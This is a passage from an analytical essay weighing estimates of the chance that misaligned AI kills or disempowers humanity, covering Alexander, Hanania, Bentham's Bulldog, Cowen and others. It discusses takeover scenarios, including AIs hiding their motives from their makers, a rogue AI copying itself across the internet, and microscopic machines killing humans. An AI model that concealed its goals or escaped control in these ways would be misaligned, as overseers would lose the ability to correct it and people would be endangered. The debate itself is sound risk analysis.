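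Alexander's figures imply a 20% to 44% chance of a similar outcome, depending on how many of his 24 percentage points for other catastrophes count as disempowerment. He considers himself more optimistic about alignment than the average person who thinks about AI safety, but the survey suggests he is near the middle. We can't tell from the survey whether the middle is right, because people who think the danger is negligible rarely choose to work on it.

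### Doubts that AI will become so powerful

Many comments on the June essay were about timing. One reader thought that if Alexander saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, he should accept a bet at three to one that employment in knowledge work would be collapsing by then. Others replied that Alexander had distinguished between what AI can do and what it is doing. He also gave a 25% chance that AI would take over half of knowledge work less than three years after AGI. Multiplying the two gives only about a 6% chance of both happening by around 2030. Alexander was not sure that employment would collapse. He said AI already wrote more than 90% of code, yet the market for programmers had barely changed.

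Another reader doubted that AI companies could fix problems such as AIs making things up. Alexander answered that people could either assume AI would stay at its current level forever or extrapolate the trend, and asked how often AIs made things up compared with three years earlier. Someone replied that technologies usually improve rapidly and then level off, as smartphones did. Someone else argued that because evolution, a very dumb process, had produced human intelligence, anyone who expects machines to stop short of it should explain why.

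A third objection was that stock market investors seemed to expect large profits for AI companies and business as usual for everyone else. One reply was that investors had valued OpenAI at $1 billion in 2019 and at about $1 trillion by 2026, so they had been badly wrong before. Another was that fund managers cannot afford a bet that loses money for years before it pays off.

Pinker's doubts are more general. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes his argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can increase without limit. Pinker thinks any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just before the human level. He also cites studies of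 rats and primates in which different mental abilities tend to go together. The AI generations that translate best likewise write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

Pinker's point about experiments fits Alexander's case for optimism. Alexander expects AIs that work openly with people to succeed first, partly because an AI plotting in secret can run far fewer experiments.

Readers of the March 2023 essay had similar doubts about nanotechnology. One wrote that bacteria have spent a billion years evolving defences, and asked what weapon a microscopic robot could use that nature hasn't tried. Another answered that large animals had also evolved for millions of years without inventing the gun. The sceptics replied that people made guns with forges and fuel, whereas a robot the size of a bacterium has to carry its own tools and build copies of itself from common materials.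 One of them concluded that such robots would have to cooperate in large colonies to do anything interesting, which would rule out Yudkowsky's story that starts with a beaker and ends with everyone dying at once.

But an AI does not have to defeat bacteria. One commenter was confident that tiny machines could kill all humans, because pandemics and crop diseases already come close enough, but was much less sure that they could also keep an AI running afterwards. If an AI still needs ordinary computer chips when it attacks, it also needs power stations and factories, and people will have longer to prepare.

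Alexander's 20% is the chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity, so many of these objections don't affect it. Someone could accept his whole argument about alignment but think there is only a 50% chance that AIs will ever pass that point, and so put the total risk at 10%.

### Hanania's ten arguments

The political commentator Richard Hanania finds the case for doom somewhat compelling but has never believed it. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, he argues that critics need only one of their objections to be right. If there are ten objections and each has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

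The arithmetic is correct. Hanania then does the same with eight real objections, using probabilities he says he made up.

| Objection | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% |
| People are fundamentally mistaken about what intelligence is | 35% |
| Alignment is fairly easy | 30% |
| Extra intelligence brings little extra advantage | 25% |
| AI will not seek power unless someone programs it to | 25% |
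| AI will be benevolent, perhaps because reason leads to morality | 10% |
| AI will find it useful to keep humans around | 10% |
| Superintelligent AIs will keep one another in check | 10% |

The chance that all eight are false is 12%. Hanania thinks people could do nothing about the danger in 40% of those cases, and that politics would stop them from acting in 40% of the rest. That leaves a 4% chance of a threat that people can do something about, which he considers high enough for some people to work on.

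The calculation treats the objections as independent, but Hanania admits that they overlap. The claim about power-seeking could be part of the claim that alignment is easy, and the two claims about the nature and value of intelligence are similar. Counting each pair as one objection, with the higher of its two probabilities, raises the calculated risk from 12% to 22%, slightly above Alexander's estimate.

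Hanania replies that it is easier to divide the objections further than to combine them. For example, he could list every way of solving alignment and give each a probability, which would make doom look less likely. But dividing a claim into parts should not change its total probability. If the parts add up to more than the original 30%, either the 30% or the numbers for the parts must be wrong.

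Even objections that do not overlap may be true or false together. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In the safer kind, each of Hanania's ten objections has a 38% chance of being true, and in the more dangerous kind each has a 2% chance. Each is still 20% likely to be true overall, but the chance that all ten are false is 41%, compared with 11% if the objections were independent.

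A true objection also has to be enough to prevent disaster. Hanania himself says that AIs checking one another could create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities. If each of the ten objections, when true, were enough to prevent disaster only half the time, the risk would be 35%.

One of Hanania's readers noticed that the method also works in reverse. If there are ten independent ways for AI to kill everyone and each is 20% likely, the chance of at least one is 89%. The same arithmetic gives an 11% risk or an 89% risk, depending on whether someone lists ways to avoid catastrophe or ways for it to happen. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing what each item would prevent. A permanent end to AI progress would block every route to disaster that depends on more powerful AI, while a vaccine against one virus would block only one route.

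Alexander's argument for optimism has some of the same structure. In June 2026, he wrote that he could think of many stories in which people win, and that all of them would have to fail for misalignment to persist. But he did not multiply their probabilities together, and he gave some weight to the pessimists' views.

### Bentham's Bulldog and the multiple-stage fallacy

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog gave an even lower estimate, a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. He listed five things that could prevent this and, instead of assuming they were independent, estimated how likely each was to work if the ones before it had failed.

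| What prevents disaster | Chance that it works | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near-miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI cannot defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He put the chance that people will use AI to cause a comparable disaster at about 8%, separately from the 2.6%. He thought even the low number was an insane risk to run, and that a reader was much more likely to die this way than in a car accident.

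Harms, who works at MIRI, replied that this was an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who divide an event into many stages tend to give each a moderate probability, so the product is small whatever the event is. They often overlook other possible ways to reach the same outcome. They also don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough when they assume that the earlier ones have gone badly.

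Harms showed how easily this can happen. Suppose someone considers each of the next hundred years separately and feels that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence is reasonable for each. Those estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction over the century, though the person may have had no reason to choose 99% for a particular year such as 2093.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and thought he had avoided it, since each of his estimates assumed that the previous defences had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply the probabilities when an argument needs several things to be true. Both points are fair, but his fourth defence matters only if ordinary training and better methods have both failed. Then it is more likely that the AIs are good at hiding their motives or that their makers are careless, and either would make it harder to notice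 a near-miss and shut everything down.

The total risk is very sensitive to these judgments. Keeping the 10% and replacing the other four numbers with 50%, 30%, 30% and 10% gives a total of 20%. None of those numbers is extreme, so two people can agree on the structure of the argument and still disagree as much as Bentham's Bulldog and Alexander do. Harms pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog was vastly more confident of a good outcome than people he respected, including Alexander.

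Harms particularly disliked the 70% estimate for ordinary training. Bentham's Bulldog had described today's AIs as friendly, but when Harms questioned him, he agreed that they were not so much "nice" as unable to pursue goals for long. Harms thinks they look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. He also argued that training an AI to please the people who rate its answers cannot make it good, because slaveholders who used this method would get an AI that argued for slavery. Harms later added that Bentham's Bulldog might have meant current methods in general, not just this one, in which case much of this criticism would fail.

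### Dangers that a good AI might not prevent

Harms's list of other routes to disaster includes a single rogue AI in a world where most AIs are aligned. One of Alexander's readers described how this could happen. The first AGI turns out to be fairly harmless, and soon thousands of researchers and hobbyists are building their own. Then someone called Bob gives a carelessly designed one too much computing power, and it copies itself across the internet. The reader wrote that a million safe AIs will not save people from Bob's unsafe one.

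This conflicts with Alexander's hope that friendly AIs will protect people from a slightly cleverer enemy. A million AIs working on defence should help a lot if attack and defence are equally hard, but they would help much less if Bob's AI needed only one working weapon while the defenders had to foresee every possible weapon and vaccinate billions of people.

Another reader thought AI would be most dangerous in the hands of people who wanted to cause harm. The AI in Alexander's essay that found new chemical weapons had done so because people told it to. The reader objected that Alexander assumed every clever human would be on humanity's side. One reply was that the first people to control a superintelligence would probably be a company or government that did not want to destroy the world. If they kept the model to themselves, others would have time to prepare, as they did with nuclear weapons.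 A third reader found that comparison alarming, because the United States had used nuclear weapons before anyone else could build them.

Alexander's 2026 figures count this kind of disaster mostly among the 24 points for other catastrophes, not in the 20%.

### Cowen and the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Some critics think nobody can say anything useful about such scenarios. In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Tyler Cowen quoted Pinker's complaint that people who worry about AI build long chains of abstract reasoning on dubious assumptions. Cowen found this harsh but close to his own view.

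Later that March, Cowen wrote that most Americans alive today have known only a period of unusual safety and no truly radical technological change, so they are poorly prepared for what AI will bring. But he argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of so large a change. He therefore saw extinction as one distant possibility among many, and did not think people should let it dominate their plans.

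Alexander called this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the argument that because people have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching, he wrote, nobody would know what it would do, but that would be no reason to relax. He added that someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question should give each answer 50%, so a number close to zero has to be based on some knowledge of the question.

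A commenter on another reply to Cowen concluded from this that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Radical uncertainty therefore counts against both Yudkowsky's 90% and Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%, but less against Alexander's estimates.

But uncertainty alone does not give Alexander's number either, because the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. If the two outcomes are that AI kills everyone or it doesn't, giving them equal odds makes extinction 50% likely. If the outcomes are extinction, dictatorship and a good future, extinction is 33% likely, and a longer list would make it even less likely. Cowen has a point that extinction is only one of many futures, though he would need a reason to think most of the others are equally likely.

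The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied to Cowen in detail, thinks they are not. He would share Cowen's agnosticism about the effects of ordinary inventions, and even about AI in the near future, but not about AI that surpasses humans. Cowen treated doom as requiring many particular predictions to come true. Mowshowitz thinks that most outcomes are terrible by human standards once human intelligence no longer shapes the future, so the danger would remain even if most details of the usual stories, including the nanotechnology, were wrong.

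Cowen and Mowshowitz disagree about what will happen by default. Cowen assumes that civilisation usually adapts, so he wants the pessimists to prove each step of their story. Mowshowitz starts by assuming that humans no longer control the world, and wants the optimists to explain why it would still suit humans. One of Alexander's readers called this kind of argument "null hypothesis football", in which each side assumes it is right until the other proves it wrong. Alexander's 2023 essay avoids some of this by describing how people might survive. His estimate depends on whether those descriptions are plausible, not on who has the burden of proof.

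### Whether the number means anything

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that people would take this for an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that a percentage makes a wild claim sound scientific when there is no data behind it. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes p(doom) as a number people make up because the real question is too complicated.

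Pinker had made a similar criticism in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the results, so a probability given for a rare event in a complex system mostly reflects the confidence of the person giving it.

Alexander would agree that his number measures confidence, but he still thinks it is worth stating. In a 2024 defence of probabilities for one-off events, he compared a fair coin with a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. The chance of heads is 50% for both, though people know far more about the first. A probability therefore doesn't show how much evidence the speaker has. He also argued that people who refuse to give numbers still have to use words like "unlikely", which are harder to compare.

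This answers the claim that the figures are meaningless, but not the worry that they mislead. A listener cannot tell whether "20%" came from a thousand past cases or from a blogger's intuition. Details also get lost when forecasts are repeated. Shendruk restated Hubinger's forecast as a chance of extinction by 2030, though Hubinger had said within the next decade. Decimals can also suggest a precision that nobody has. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports an estimate that had been 3.38% about a year earlier. The digits after the decimal point mean very little when an estimate can grow about fivefold in a year.

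Pinker now mocks Alexander's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone by pointing out that it is higher than the odds a betting market gave Marco Rubio of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison shows how large a claim Alexander is making, but not that it is wrong. Traders who misjudge Rubio will lose money in 2028, but nobody could collect a winning bet on extinction. Pinker also suggests 2027 as the likely date, because it was the most likely year in the *AI 2027* scenario. In the future Alexander considers most likely, the point of no return comes about a decade later.

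Better forecasters may not solve the problem. Alexander reported in November 2026 that AIs now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but he says people still have to learn how much worse the AIs do on other kinds. Forecasts of extinction are especially hard to test, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

Harms dislikes p(doom) for a different reason. He thinks it turns an argument about AI into an argument about whether someone is too confident. A reader can examine the reasons given in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without first deciding how confident to be. Harms even thinks non-experts are making a mistake if they read only that book and become as pessimistic as its authors.

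Readers can nevertheless notice disagreements in numbers that they would miss in words. One reader on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, quoted Alexander's 2023 comparison of the risks with and without AI. The reader picked out the 50% risk without AI as the important claim, called the passage "very alarming", and found it far more pessimistic than their own view. They wanted people to investigate the claim because it would matter a great deal whether it was true.

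Alexander does not seem to have become much more hopeful about a world without AI. At the rates he made up in 2026 for a 30-year pause, the risks over a century would add up to about 40%.
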